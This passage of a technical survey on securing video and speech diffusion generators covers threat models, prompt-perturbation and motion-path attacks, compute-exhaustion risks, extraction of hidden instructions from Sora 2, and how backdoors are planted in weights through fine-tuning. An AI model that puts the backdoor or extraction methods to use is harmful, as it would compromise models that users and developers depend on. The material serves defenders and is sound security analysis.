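# Security of video and speech diffusion models: entry points, attacks, defences and misuse

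## How video and speech diffusion generators work and how they are offered

A diffusion model generates data, such as a picture, a video or a recording, by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. The technique became the main method of image generation around 2022 and has since spread to video and speech, and more recently to systems that produce a clip with its soundtrack. Users steer these systems with text, a photograph, a voice recording or another clip. Attackers can steer them through the same inputs, and the systems can copy the faces and voices of people who may never have used them.

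Securing a generator involves keeping harmful material out of its output, keeping hidden behaviour out of its weights, finding out what it leaks about its training data, and making copies of real people harder to produce or easier to trace. Researchers did most of the early work on these problems with still-image models. Whether their results carry over to video or speech depends largely on how video and speech models differ from image models.

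### Denoising and flow matching

Training starts by ruining good data. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, a survey mostly of image models, describe a forward process that mixes Gaussian noise into a training example little by little until nothing of the example remains. A neural network receives the half-ruined example and the step number, and learns to predict the noise. The training loss is the squared error of that prediction. Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion*, give the version for a model that follows a text prompt and works on a latent, meaning a compressed representation of the picture:

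$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $y$ is the prompt, $\tau_\theta$ is the text encoder, $\epsilon$ is the added noise and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of it. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples, noise draws and steps. A model tends to have a lower loss on items it was trained on, and many membership inference tests use this to decide from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data.

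To generate a sample, the system starts with pure noise, runs the network to estimate the noise in it, removes a portion and repeats. Truong and colleagues cite 1,000 steps for an early design. They also describe a faster sampler, the denoising diffusion implicit model (DDIM), which skips steps but somewhat reduces quality.

Flow matching is closely related to diffusion and is common in recent speech and video models. In its simplest form, it draws a straight line from a noise sample $\epsilon$ to a data sample $z_0$, picks a point on the line, and trains the network to predict the velocity there, which is $z_0 - \epsilon$. The loss has the same form as above, with the velocity as the target. Generation starts at the noise end and follows the predicted velocity to the data end. Given the noisy point and the step, an engineer can convert a velocity estimate into a noise estimate and back,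 so an attack on a diffusion model usually has an obvious counterpart for flow matching, but its success rate has to be measured again.

### Steering the generation

A text encoder, usually a ready-made language model, turns the prompt into a list of vectors. In the latent diffusion design that Wei and colleagues describe, the denoising network then uses these vectors through cross-attention. Each position in the latent computes a query, each text vector supplies a key and a value, and the position takes in a blend of the values, weighted by how well its query matches each key. Because the denoising network works on the vectors and never on the words themselves, a filter that checks the words can misjudge what the generator will draw. Many prompt attacks exploit this mismatch.

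Models trained on prompts often follow them too loosely. Most systems strengthen the match with classifier-free guidance, which estimates the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference. Exaggerating it more makes the output follow the prompt more closely but reduces variety. Some faster models learn to approximate the combined estimate in a single pass.

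Anything that steers generation is called a conditioning input, and text is only one kind. Image-to-video generation animates a supplied picture, typically by encoding it into a latent that takes the place of the first frame. Other inputs reach the model through extra layers that a developer adds after the main training. Wei and colleagues describe two such additions for image models. Uni-ControlNet accepts edge maps, depth maps and segmentation masks, while GLIGEN freezes the original weights and adds trainable layers for layout information. Each addition is another part to check, and it may come from a different developer than the base model.

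After the last denoising step, a decoder turns the latent back into pixels or sound. Each decoder works with a particular latent format, because during training an encoder learns to compress data into that format and the decoder learns to restore it.

### Video: compressing time and attending across it

A video autoencoder compresses time as well as space. It is usually causal, meaning that the encoding of each frame depends only on that frame and earlier ones. The first frame gets its own latent frame, and each later latent frame encodes several video frames. This lets one autoencoder handle both still images and video, and in image-to-video generation the first latent frame can hold the supplied image.

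The autoencoders in the open models HunyuanVideo and Wan 2.1 compress video 4 times in time and 8 by 8 in space. A clip of 121 frames at 1280 by 720 pixels lasts about five seconds at 24 frames a second. The autoencoder encodes the first frame on its own and the other 120 in groups of four, which gives 31 latent frames of 160 by 90. The model then cuts each latent frame into patches of 2 by 2 and treats each patch as one token, so each latent frame becomes a grid of 80 by 45 tokens. The whole clip becomes 31 × 80 × 45 = 111,600 tokens, compared with 3,600 for a single image of the same size.

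Attention, the operation that lets tokens exchange information, compares every token with every other, so 31 times as many tokens means 961 times as many comparisons. Many earlier video models avoided most of these comparisons by alternating between attention among the patches of one frame and attention between patches at the same position in different frames. For the clip above, this cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of about 31. Larger recent models often run full attention over space and time together, which handles motion better because a moving object rarely stays in the same patch.

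A change to one input frame can affect every frame of the output, through the shared latent frames and through attention, so attack results for single images are weak evidence about video. An attack that has to compute gradients through 111,600 tokens and dozens of steps also needs a lot of computation, which gives researchers a strong reason to use short, low-resolution clips. The clip length and resolution in a study therefore affect whether its numbers apply to a commercial service.

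Memory limits how many frames a model can denoise at once. To make a longer video, a system can generate it in chunks, conditioning each chunk on the last frames of the one before. Small errors tend to build up from chunk to chunk. Some papers call such models autoregressive because each chunk depends on earlier ones, although the models still produce every chunk by denoising. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) describes the Seedance 2.5 model as generating 30 seconds of video in one pass and reaching several minutes through further rounds of extension. Each extension uses earlier output as input, and a check on the first request covers only part of the finished video.

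### Speech: spectrograms, vocoders and borrowed voices

Speech generators process much less data than video generators. A typical one denoises a mel spectrogram, which shows how much energy each frequency band carries over time. At 24,000 audio samples per second and one column for every 256 samples, ten seconds of speech takes up about 938 columns. The spectrogram leaves out the phase of the sound waves, so a second network, the vocoder, has to construct a playable waveform from it. Other systems denoise the latent of a neural audio codec, a learned compressor for sound, and use the codec's own decoder instead of a vocoder.

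Zero-shot voice cloning generates speech from new text in the voice of a short recording, without retraining the model. Voicebox, which Meta presented in 2023, and F5-TTS, an open model from 2024, treat this as filling a gap. The system adds a blank stretch after the spectrogram of the reference recording, takes the transcript of the recording followed by the new text, and fills the blank so that it continues the recording. The voice carries over because a sudden change of speaker would be a poor continuation. Other designs reduce the recording to a vector that represents the speaker. This difference affects protective perturbations, which are faint changes that a speaker can add to a recording so that generators copy it badly. A perturbation that corrupts a speaker vector may not disturb a system that works on the spectrogram directly.

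Many well-known speech systems use diffusion only in part or not at all. An autoregressive system generates speech as a sequence of discrete tokens, each depending on those before it, much as a language model generates text. Hybrid systems run an autoregressive stage followed by a diffusion or flow-matching stage.

| System | Type | What it generates | Copies a voice from a short recording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
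| Grad-TTS (2021) | Diffusion | Mel spectrogram, then vocoder | No |
| NaturalSpeech 2 (2023) | Diffusion | Codec latent, then codec decoder | Yes |
| Voicebox (2023) | Flow matching | Mel spectrogram, then vocoder | Yes |
| F5-TTS (2024) | Flow matching | Mel spectrogram, then vocoder | Yes |
| VALL-E (2023) | Mainly autoregressive | Codec tokens, then codec decoder | Yes |
| CosyVoice (2024) | Hybrid: autoregressive, then flow matching | Speech tokens, mel spectrogram, then vocoder | Yes |
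| Seed-TTS (2024) | Hybrid: autoregressive, then diffusion | Speech tokens, acoustic features, then vocoder | Yes |

A product name does not always identify the type of generator. ByteDance, for example, built a second version of Seed-TTS that uses diffusion throughout. The type affects which attacks work. An attack that manipulates the choice of the next token cannot work on F5-TTS, which has no such step, and an attack on the denoising stage of a hybrid does not affect its first stage.

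### Sound and picture together

Until recently, video generators produced silent footage and a separate model added sound. Joint models denoise both at once and exchange information between the two streams, which helps match lips to speech. *Découpage* (2026), a paper on generating long videos with many shots, outlines the main designs. The research model SyncFlow connects an audio transformer and a video transformer that run side by side. ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 Pro is a diffusion transformer with two interacting branches. Google's Veo 3 denoises audio latents, which extend over time, together with video latents, which extend over space and time. MM-Sonate adds control over individual speech sounds and takes the voice's timbre from a reference recording, so a video generator can perform zero-shot voice cloning. *Native Audio-Visual Alignment for Generation* (2026) cites similar work from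 open research, including LTX-2, MOVA and Ovi, which has twin audio and video backbones.

Whether the newest commercial systems are diffusion models is often a guess. *Seedance 2.0* (2026), ByteDance's paper on the successor to 1.5 Pro, describes a unified architecture for joint generation, but *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the architecture, parameter count and training data as undisclosed. Judging by its predecessor, Seedance 2.0 is probably a diffusion model, but findings about it still concern a closed service whose type is unconfirmed.

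Joint generation can also produce features that the input did not contain. According to ETV Bharat's *Why ByteDance’s Seedance 2.0 Faced Hollywood Fury Over Deepfake Videos* (2026), Seedance 2.0 could accurately produce a person's voice characteristics from pictures of the face alone. This claim comes from a news report, not a controlled test. If it is true, withholding recordings of one's voice offers less protection than it seems to.

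### What a hosted service accepts

Seedance 2.0 came out in China in February 2026 and accepts text, images, audio and video in one request. Its paper gives limits of 9 images, 3 video clips and 3 audio clips, and an output of 4 to 15 seconds at 480p or 720p. ETV Bharat reports a limit of 12 files in total, so a request can't include the maximum number of every type. The text prompt can assign each file a role, such as using one image as the first frame and one clip as the reference for camera movement.

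These limits allow up to 150 different mixes of inputs, counting only the number of files of each kind and including text alone. A tester who tries only text prompts and single images covers a small fraction of them. ByteDance Seed's newer model, Seedance 2.5, launched on 31 July 2026, takes up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips, which allows 3,751 mixes by the same count.

### Apps, programming interfaces and open weights

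Companies offer these models in a few forms, and the form determines who can inspect requests, who holds the weights and who can switch off filters.

| Form | Prompts | Weights | Filters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| App or website | The user writes them; the operator can rewrite or refuse them | The developer, or a host it trusts | The operator |
| Programming interface | The customer's software assembles them; the provider can refuse them | The developer, or a host it trusts | The provider, plus whatever the customer adds |
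| Platform that resells other firms' models | They pass through the platform first, then the model's provider | The developer, or a host it trusts | Platform and provider, each for its own part |
| Open weights on the user's machine | The user | The user | The user, who can remove them |

One model can appear in several rows. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that Seedance 2.0 is available in the video editor CapCut, on the Dreamina website, through ByteDance's programming interfaces and at outside firms such as Higgsfield. The article says CapCut blocks input images with real faces or copyrighted characters. The other routes may not have the same block, so a safety test of Seedance 2.0 covers only the route tested, on the date of the test. 凤凰网科技's *字节Seedance 2.5视频模型API上线，原生支持30秒视频直出* (2026), a Chinese technology report, says the interface for its successor, Seedance 2.5, opened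 on ByteDance's cloud service Volcano Engine on 7 August 2026, and names six other platforms that carried the model at the same time. Creative Bloq's *So, what are the best AI video generators* reports that Adobe Firefly offers models from Google, Kling, Runway and Luma inside Adobe's software.

A developer that releases open weights gives up most of its control over the model. A strong recent example is MiniMax H3, a 33-billion-parameter model that generates clips with stereo sound. The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model* reports that it accepts the same 9 images, 3 clips and 3 audio files as Seedance 2.0, and that users can fine-tune it on their own footage or characters. MiniMax kept closed a module for 2K resolution and another that translates prompts and reference files into a structured format. 智东西's *又一国产模型重磅开源！有声视频编辑全球第一，16家芯片及平台首日适配* (2026) reports that the open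 base model runs in common tools such as diffusers and ComfyUI, while MiniMax offers the two closed modules through its interface. The downloaded base model therefore lacks any checks that MiniMax builds into those modules. The licence restricts commercial use to companies with less than $20 million in revenue, but this doesn't stop people who are willing to ignore the licence.

A trade in adapters has grown up around open weights. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes a base model's behaviour, for instance by adding a character or a visual style. The most common kind, a LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 LoRA stores 131,072 numbers, compared with almost 17 million in the original, a ratio of 1 to 128. This small size makes adapters easy to share and easy to load without much thought.

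Speech models come in the same forms. Anyone can download F5-TTS, while Meta announced Voicebox without releasing the weights.

Open video models now rank near the top, so it has become hard to defend treating them as a lesser risk, as was possible when they lagged well behind. Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, which ranks models by blind user votes, had Seedance 2.0 first at 1191 points in August 2026 and the open model MiniMax H3 second at 1184. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026), which summarises a November ranking from another site, still has an open model in the top three. It also reports that built-in sound is now normal and clips of 15 to 30 seconds are standard.

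The list of major services changes every few months. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a Chinese hands-on test from mid-November 2026, compares Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0, Vidu Q4 Preview and Wan 3.0, and mentions Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash from 5 November. Sora is not among them. A notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) states that the product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, so studies of Sora 2 describe something the public can no longer use. It may return in another form. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) relays an October report of talks to give a film startup enough access to customise the model substantially. It was unclear whether that access would include the weights, and no deal had been confirmed.

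### What an attacker can reach

Wei and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access the attacker has the weights, the architecture and the code. With black-box access the attacker can only send requests and look at the outputs. With gray-box access the attacker can extract the network's intermediate output at each denoising step but cannot read the parameters.

Open weights give white-box access and hosted services normally give black-box access, but some cases are less clear. A user of MiniMax H3 has white-box access to the base model and black-box access to the two closed modules. A business partner who can customise a model without holding its weights does not fit any of the three levels well. An attacker with only black-box access to a model can also develop an attack on an open model and try it on the closed one, which researchers call transfer.

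Black-box testing also costs money. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* gives a price of $0.30 per second of Seedance 2.0 output through Higgsfield. At that price, a thousand clips would cost $1,200 at the minimum length of four seconds and $4,500 at the maximum of fifteen. This limits attackers a little and probably limits academic testers more.

### Reading the numbers

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach the goal defined by the study. The rate depends heavily on that definition. One study counts a success when the service returns any video, while another counts it only when human judges find the video harmful. Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt independently succeeds 10% of the time, that chance is 65% after ten attempts.

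A guard model is a separate model that classifies requests or outputs as safe or harmful. Its recall is the share of harmful items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Neither measure means much alone, since a guard that flags everything has perfect recall. The share of requests that are harmful also matters. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, a guard with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% flags 90 harmful requests and 198 harmless ones, so more than two thirds of the requests it flags are harmless.

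Both figures depend on where the operator sets the threshold for flagging. The AUC, or area under the curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 for pure guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Researchers often use it for membership inference, where it can badly understate the harm. A test that identifies 5% of the training items with certainty and guesses on the rest has an AUC of 0.525, barely above chance, even though it exposes those items. In such cases, the share of training items that a test identifies at a very low false positive rate is a better measure.

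## Listing the entry points and testing altered inputs

A threat model lists the ways an attacker could harm a system, what each attack requires and what it would damage. Each product needs its own, because a hosted app with filters has different weak points from the same model running on a user's own machine. The defender follows a request from the user to the finished clip and lists every place where text, media, weights or data enter the system. For each place, the defender notes who can reach it, what needs protecting there and which security property an attack would violate.

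*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the three properties in the classification by NIST, the US standards agency: integrity (the output is what it should be), availability (the service responds in reasonable time) and confidentiality (private information stays private). These properties do not cover a common problem with generators. When a user animates a stranger's photograph, all three can hold, but the video may still harm the stranger. The table therefore adds safety, which is also one of the six groups of threats that Wei and colleagues survey.

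| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | Asset at risk | Property violated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | An account, or control of an app or plugin that handles other people's prompts | The video or speech the user wanted; people whom a harmful output would hurt | Integrity, safety |
| Reference images, recordings and clips | An account and a copy of someone's photo or voice | That person's likeness and voice | Safety |
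| Control signals, such as motion paths | Control of software between the user and the model | The motion the user wanted | Integrity |
| Prompt-rewriting model | An account | Hidden instructions; the meaning of the prompt | Confidentiality, integrity |
| Weights and adapters | The ability to publish or replace a file that others load, or to copy a closed one | The model's behaviour, for instance through a backdoor; the developer's investment | Integrity, confidentiality |
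| Training data | The ability to publish media that a developer collects, or to query the trained model | The model's behaviour; private items in the data | Integrity, confidentiality |
| Outputs | A copy of the generated clips | The watermark; abilities that a rival can copy by training on the clips | Integrity, confidentiality |
| Computing time | One account or many | Other users' access; the budget of whoever pays | Availability |

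How much each row matters depends on the product. When the model runs on a user's own machine, the last row mostly doesn't apply, because attackers can't send the model requests. The row on weights becomes urgent, because the user may load adapters from strangers.

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) sorts attacks by direction: data to data (removing a watermark), data to model (poisoning the training set), model to data (extracting training items) and model to model (cloning). A list of entry points with nothing under one of these headings is probably incomplete. Attacks on computing time fit none of the four, so they need their own row.

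An attacker can also achieve the same effect through different rows of the table. Gu and colleagues separate what makes a computation resource-intensive from how an attacker triggers it, and separating an attack's effect from its entry point helps with the rest of the table too. For example, an attacker can ruin the motion in a video through the prompt, the control signal or tampered weights, and a defence at one of these leaves the others open.

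### What time, sound and reference media add

An image generator has most of the same entry points, but video and speech make several of them harder to guard.

The meaning of a video depends partly on the order of its frames, so a sequence can be harmful or unrealistic even when each frame looks fine on its own. A user can also split a harmful request between a text, a photograph and a recording. Checks that examine one frame or one file at a time can miss both problems.

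Errors also carry forward within a clip and from one extension of it to the next, so a small deviation that keeps building up is a more effective attack than separate disturbances. *CtrlAttack* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shifted the path that an object was supposed to follow. Against one image-to-video system, AnyI2V, 85% of its black-box attacks succeeded when the shifts built up smoothly over time, compared with 22% when it shifted each frame independently.

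A reference photograph and a short recording can specify one particular man, whereas a text prompt such as "a middle-aged man with a deep voice" fits many. That person may have no account with the service and no way to object. Combining files increases the risk, because a service may find nothing wrong with the face or the voice on its own and still produce a video in which a real person appears to say something they never said.

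Sound is a second output channel, so checking only the frames misses a threat spoken over harmless pictures. Adding a transcript check still doesn't identify whose voice is used. Mindgard's *Lights, Camera… Leakage* (2025), a security vendor's account of its own work, reports that researchers recovered hidden instructions from Sora 2, most cleanly through its audio. Operators should write such instructions assuming that outsiders will read them, and should enforce important rules elsewhere.

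Finally, each request takes more computation, which makes computing time a more attractive target. The five-second clip in the earlier example takes 111,600 tokens, compared with 3,600 for an image of the same size.

There is still little research on these differences. *Image-to-Video Diffusion* (2026) reviews the whole field of image-to-video generation, and its passage on security cites one study on protecting photographs and one on eliciting malicious videos, each the first of its kind.

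### Spoiling a video by changing a word

Some attacks aim only to degrade the output. Users gain nothing from degrading their own output, so the attacker has to alter someone else's prompt before it reaches the generator, for instance through an autocomplete plugin or an app that assembles prompts for its customers.

Li, Min and colleagues (2025), in *T2VAttack*, tested how much damage a small alteration can do. They had black-box access to four open text-to-video models: ModelScope, CogVideoX, Open-Sora and HunyuanVideo. They call all four diffusion models, although the tested versions of Open-Sora and HunyuanVideo use flow matching. Their attack looks for an altered prompt $X'$ that solves

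$$\max_{X'}\; f(G(X)) - f(G(X')) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(X, X') \ge \epsilon$$

Here $X$ is the original prompt, $G$ is the generator, $f$ scores the video and $g$ measures how similar the two prompts are. The attacker wants a prompt that lowers the score as much as possible while staying close to the original.

They used two versions of $f$, each with its own goal. The semantic goal is a video that no longer matches the original prompt. A separate model turns the original prompt and the video into vectors, and the score is the similarity between them. The temporal goal is a video in which little moves. Its score adds up the optical flow, an estimate of how far things move between neighbouring frames, so a still picture gets the lowest score. A tester who scores each frame separately would miss a failure of motion, because every frame can still look right.

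The substitution attack swaps up to three important words for near-synonyms, and the insertion attack adds one word. In both attacks, the attacker generates videos from many candidate prompts and uses the scores to choose among the prompts. The scores below run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Match with prompt: before | After substitution | After insertion | Motion: before | After substitution | After insertion |
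| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScope | 81.1 | 56.7 | 56.0 | 45.2 | 9.3 | 3.4 |
| CogVideoX | 79.8 | 52.7 | 55.1 | 83.6 | 29.3 | 20.7 |
| Open-Sora | 80.1 | 54.5 | 50.0 | 67.9 | 19.4 | 5.5 |
| HunyuanVideo | 83.0 | 58.8 | 61.6 | 72.1 | 36.6 | 42.2 |

Inserting a single word reduced measured motion by about 92% in ModelScope and Open-Sora. In some of the semantic examples, the main subject disappeared from the video.

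These results are worst cases, though, because the attack keeps the most damaging of many candidates. With an eighth as many trials, ModelScope's semantic score fell by 11.9 points instead of 25.1. Most stray words in a prompt would do less harm. The attack also optimises the same automatic scores that measure its success, and changes in those scores can differ from what a viewer would notice. Li and colleagues found that some attacks on CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo lowered the motion score by shrinking the moving object or reducing motion in the background.

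The clips were also small. All lasted two seconds, and HunyuanVideo's were 512 by 320 pixels, or 8,320 tokens, about 7% as many as in the five-second clip above. Li and colleagues found that resolution has little effect on HunyuanVideo's scores for unaltered prompts, but this doesn't show how well the attack works on larger videos. They used small clips because generating video is slow. They say HunyuanVideo takes up to 50 minutes per video at its highest-quality setting, so sixty trials could take 50 hours. Sixty four-second clips from Seedance 2.0 would cost $72 at the price of $0.30 a second reported earlier, which an attacker could easily afford.

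HunyuanVideo kept more of its motion than the other three models. Li and colleagues credit its prompt rewriter, a language model that rewords the user's prompt before the generator receives it, and write that it neutralises the insertion attack. This is plausible, since a rewriter may drop a word that doesn't fit or surround it with details that make clear what the scene should show. But "neutralises" is too strong, because the attack still removed 41% of the motion and lowered the semantic score by 21 points. They also don't compare HunyuanVideo with and without the rewriter, and it differs from the other models in size and text encoder as well. A rewriter may well help, but it adds another entry point, so filters have to check its output as well as the user's prompt.

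Misspelling the inserted word to disguise it from human readers weakened the attack. On ModelScope, the semantic score fell by 19.8 points instead of 25.1. Software can often detect and correct such misspellings, so spelling correction is an easy extra defence, though it does nothing against correctly spelled words.

Li and colleagues also adapted an attack from image generators that shifts the text encoder's output vectors without using feedback from finished videos. It lowered the semantic score by 3.3 points at most, and motion slightly increased in Open-Sora and HunyuanVideo. On ModelScope, how far the vectors moved had almost no correlation with the damage to the video (rank correlations from 0.01 to 0.08). The comparison slightly favours the new attacks, which used feedback from dozens of videos. Still, a defender can't take success against an image model, or a large shift in the text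 vectors, as evidence that an attack works on video.

### Altering the path of a moving object

Some image-to-video systems accept a path along with the picture, so a user can specify where a car or a dog should go. Xu and colleagues treat this path as an entry point. They tested four diffusion-based research systems from 2024 and 2025 (MOFT, DragAnything, SG-I2V and AnyI2V) on 100 clips. The attacker aimed to make the object leave its path while the video still looked good.

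Reported success rates were 90% to 94% with white-box access and 81% to 89% with black-box access, but an attack counted as a success if the object ended up any further from its path than in the unaltered run. The average distance from the path, a more informative measure, rose by 19% to 32% in the white-box tests and by only 9% to 13% in the black-box tests. The lenient definition of success doesn't fully explain the high rates, because weakened versions of the attack on AnyI2V succeeded only 15% to 35% of the time by the same definition.

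A more basic problem is that the black-box test may partly measure how well the model follows its input. The attacker alters the path that the model receives, and Xu and colleagues then measure how far the output is from the original path. A model that faithfully followed the altered path would also drift from the original. The white-box attack does interfere with the model's internal features, but someone who can do that during generation already controls the machine and has easier ways to ruin a video.

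The claim that the videos still look good also needs some qualification. According to the abstract, FID, a measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, changes by no more than 6, but in the paper's results for SG-I2V it rises from 77.5 to 89.7.

Software that passes a user's motion path to a model should protect it from tampering, just as it should protect the prompt. A service can also compare the motion in the finished clip with the path the user drew. This check must use a copy of the path saved before any outside software handled it.

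### Speech has no equivalent test

No published study appears to have run equivalent tests on diffusion or flow-matching speech generators, making small changes to the text or the reference recording and measuring how much the speech degrades. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) is the nearest work, but it studies systems that remove noise from existing recordings. The diffusion-based system in that study was harder for an attacker to control than the others, and the changes needed to attack it were easier to hear. This result gives little reason to expect the same of a system that generates new speech from text.

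A tester could adapt T2VAttack to speech by keeping its structure and replacing its scores. The share of wrong words in an automatic transcript would replace the score for how well the video matches the prompt, and speaker similarity, pauses and speaking rate would need their own scores. For systems such as F5-TTS, a false transcript of the reference recording would probably disturb the alignment between text and sound, so the transcript belongs on the list of inputs to alter. Generating speech takes much less compute than generating video, so compute is a poor reason for this gap.

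### What a long request costs

Denial of service means making a system too slow or too expensive for its legitimate users. For a video generator, the token count gives a good estimate of how much work a request causes. Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, give this formula for the operations that self-attention needs in each pass through the network:

$$F_{\text{attention}} = N\,(8\ell d^2 + 4\ell^2 d)$$

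Here $N$ is the number of layers, $\ell$ the number of tokens and $d$ the length of the vector for each token. The first term covers work on each token separately, and the second covers comparisons between tokens. The second is larger whenever $\ell$ exceeds $2d$, which is usually the case for video because $d$ is usually a few thousand and a video has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Delavande and colleagues timed the small version of Wan 2.1, a flow-matching model, on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Running time grew roughly with the square of the number of frames, up to 100 frames, the most they tested. Doubling both height and width quadruples the number of tokens, so it takes about 16 times as much work. Doubling the number of denoising steps doubled the running time.

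Suppose a service offered the same clip lengths as the Seedance models and used Wan 2.1's compression and full attention over each clip. At 24 frames a second, its requests would compare as follows.

| Request | Tokens | Tokens relative to 4 seconds at 720p | Comparisons relative to 4 seconds at 720p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 seconds, 832 by 480 | 39,000 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 seconds, 1280 by 720 | 90,000 | 1 | 1 |
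| 15 seconds, 1280 by 720 | 327,600 | 3.64 | 13.2 |
| 30 seconds, 1280 by 720 | 651,600 | 7.24 | 52.4 |

The actual amount of computation lies between the last two columns, because some of the work grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. For long clips it should be closer to the last column. If the service charged by the second, a 15-second clip would earn 3.75 times as much as a four-second one but could require about 13 times as much computation. Reference clips may also add work if the model puts them into the same token sequence as the output. Three four-second references would then raise a four-second request from 90,000 tokens to 360,000, with 16 times as many comparisons.

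The choice of model affects time and energy use even more. At their default settings, which differ in length and resolution, AnimateDiff took 0.68 seconds per clip and the large version of Wan 2.1 took 1,875 seconds (31 minutes). The large version of Wan 2.1 used about 415 watt-hours per clip, nearly 3,000 times as much as AnimateDiff.

### Where attackers have slowed models down

Gu and colleagues survey attacks in which a single normal-looking input makes a model do far more work than usual. Because these attacks don't need the huge numbers of requests that ordinary network attacks rely on, they can get past a limit on the number of requests. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) recounts an early case on a live service, in which researchers made Microsoft Azure's translator respond 6,000 times more slowly.

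*VIDDoS* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the same kind of attack on models that answer questions about videos. With white-box access, the researchers altered footage so that three such models gave very long answers to yes-or-no questions. On driving footage, Qwen3-VL's average answer grew from 2 tokens to about 395, and the time it took grew from 0.16 seconds to 15.57. That is a slowdown of almost 100 times, although the abstract gives it as more than 15 times, a figure that matches the number of seconds added. A cap of 512 tokens per answer limited the damage. Alterations prepared on driving footage worked much less well on general videos, where one model's answers averaged 63 tokens.

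None of this transfers directly to a diffusion generator. A question-answering model writes until it produces an end marker, and the attack keeps it from producing one. A diffusion generator normally runs a fixed number of steps on a fixed number of tokens. In Wan 2.1, the text encoder pads or cuts every prompt to 512 tokens, so the wording has no effect on running time, as Delavande and colleagues point out.

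There is correspondingly little published evidence of attacks on generators. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues compiled a long table of attacks on image classifiers, translators and speech recognisers. It includes one attack tested on GANs, an older type of generator, and none on diffusion models. Gu and colleagues don't name diffusion generators in the scope of their survey either. Delavande and colleagues measured ordinary use, not deliberate attempts to overload a system.

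A diffusion generator is probably hard to slow down with an altered input but easy to overload with ordinary large requests. Some components around it are more vulnerable to altered inputs. A prompt rewriter and the autoregressive first stage of a hybrid speech system such as CosyVoice can both run too long because they generate output token by token. Shortcuts that skip work on easy clips may also be open to attack, because a clip that defeats the shortcut requires the full computation.

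### Quotas, length limits and queues

An operator can calculate how much computing time a video will need before generating it, and so can refuse a request that would take too much. Gu and colleagues distinguish limits on the work that enters a compute-heavy stage from limits on the results that leave it. Rejecting a request for a 30-second video saves the computing time that would be spent if the service generated the full clip and then cut it to ten seconds. A prompt rewriter needs a cap on its output tokens that stops it while it is still writing. A speech service should limit the seconds of speech as well as the characters of text, because speaking rates vary.

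Quotas work best when they limit computation instead of the number of requests. Under a limit of 20 clips a day, a user of the service in the table could order 20 short clips or 20 clips of 15 seconds, and the 20 long clips could require about 265 times the computation of a single short clip. A quota based on the square of the token count would account for this difference. It should count extensions as part of the original clip, so that users can't get around the length limit with a series of short continuations. Customers who pay by use also need a spending cap, because a thief with their access key could run up their bill without slowing the service.

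Extra requests cause an outage when they exceed the service's spare capacity. Ten H100s, each running the large Wan 2.1 at its default settings, can together finish 19.2 clips an hour. If legitimate users request 15 an hour, the service can keep up. An attacker who adds five an hour, too few to trigger any ordinary rate limit, raises the total to 20, and the queue then grows for as long as the attack lasts.

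The operator can limit how many jobs each account runs at once, take jobs from different accounts in turn, and put long clips in a separate queue so that they don't hold up short ones. Cancelling jobs that users have abandoned frees capacity, and refusing new jobs when the queue is full keeps waiting times predictable. An attacker with many accounts can get around per-account limits, so a service with free accounts also needs to limit their combined usage. All these controls inconvenience some honest users, particularly filmmakers who need many long clips.

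The operator has to decide in advance what happens under overload. If a service skips its output check when the check takes too long, an attacker can bypass the check by overloading the service. The service should hold the clip until the check finishes, even if this lengthens the delay.

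## Checking downloaded weights and adapters for backdoors

Downloaded weights may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word in the prompt, a pattern in a reference image or a sequence of camera movements. Without the trigger, the generator works normally, so the person who downloaded it has no reason to suspect anything. Quotas and queues don't help because they act on requests, and the backdoor is already in the weights.

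An attacker usually plants a backdoor by fine-tuning a good model on a mixture of examples. Most of them pair an ordinary input with an ordinary video, and the rest pair an input containing the trigger with the video the attacker wants. For a flow-matching model the loss is roughly

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta(z_t, c) - v \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta(\tilde z_t, \tilde c) - \tilde v \rVert_2^2$$

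Here $c$ is the conditioning input, $v$ is the velocity the network should predict, tildes mark examples with the trigger, and $\lambda$ sets how much those examples count. The first term is the ordinary training loss, which keeps normal output good. Since triggered inputs are rare in normal use, the two terms need not conflict much.

Testers are unlikely to stumble on a rare backdoor trigger, but somebody has to put it into the input, for instance through a plugin that handles other people's prompts. A common phrase needs no such help because ordinary users enter it themselves, but testers will also enter it.

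### Who could plant one

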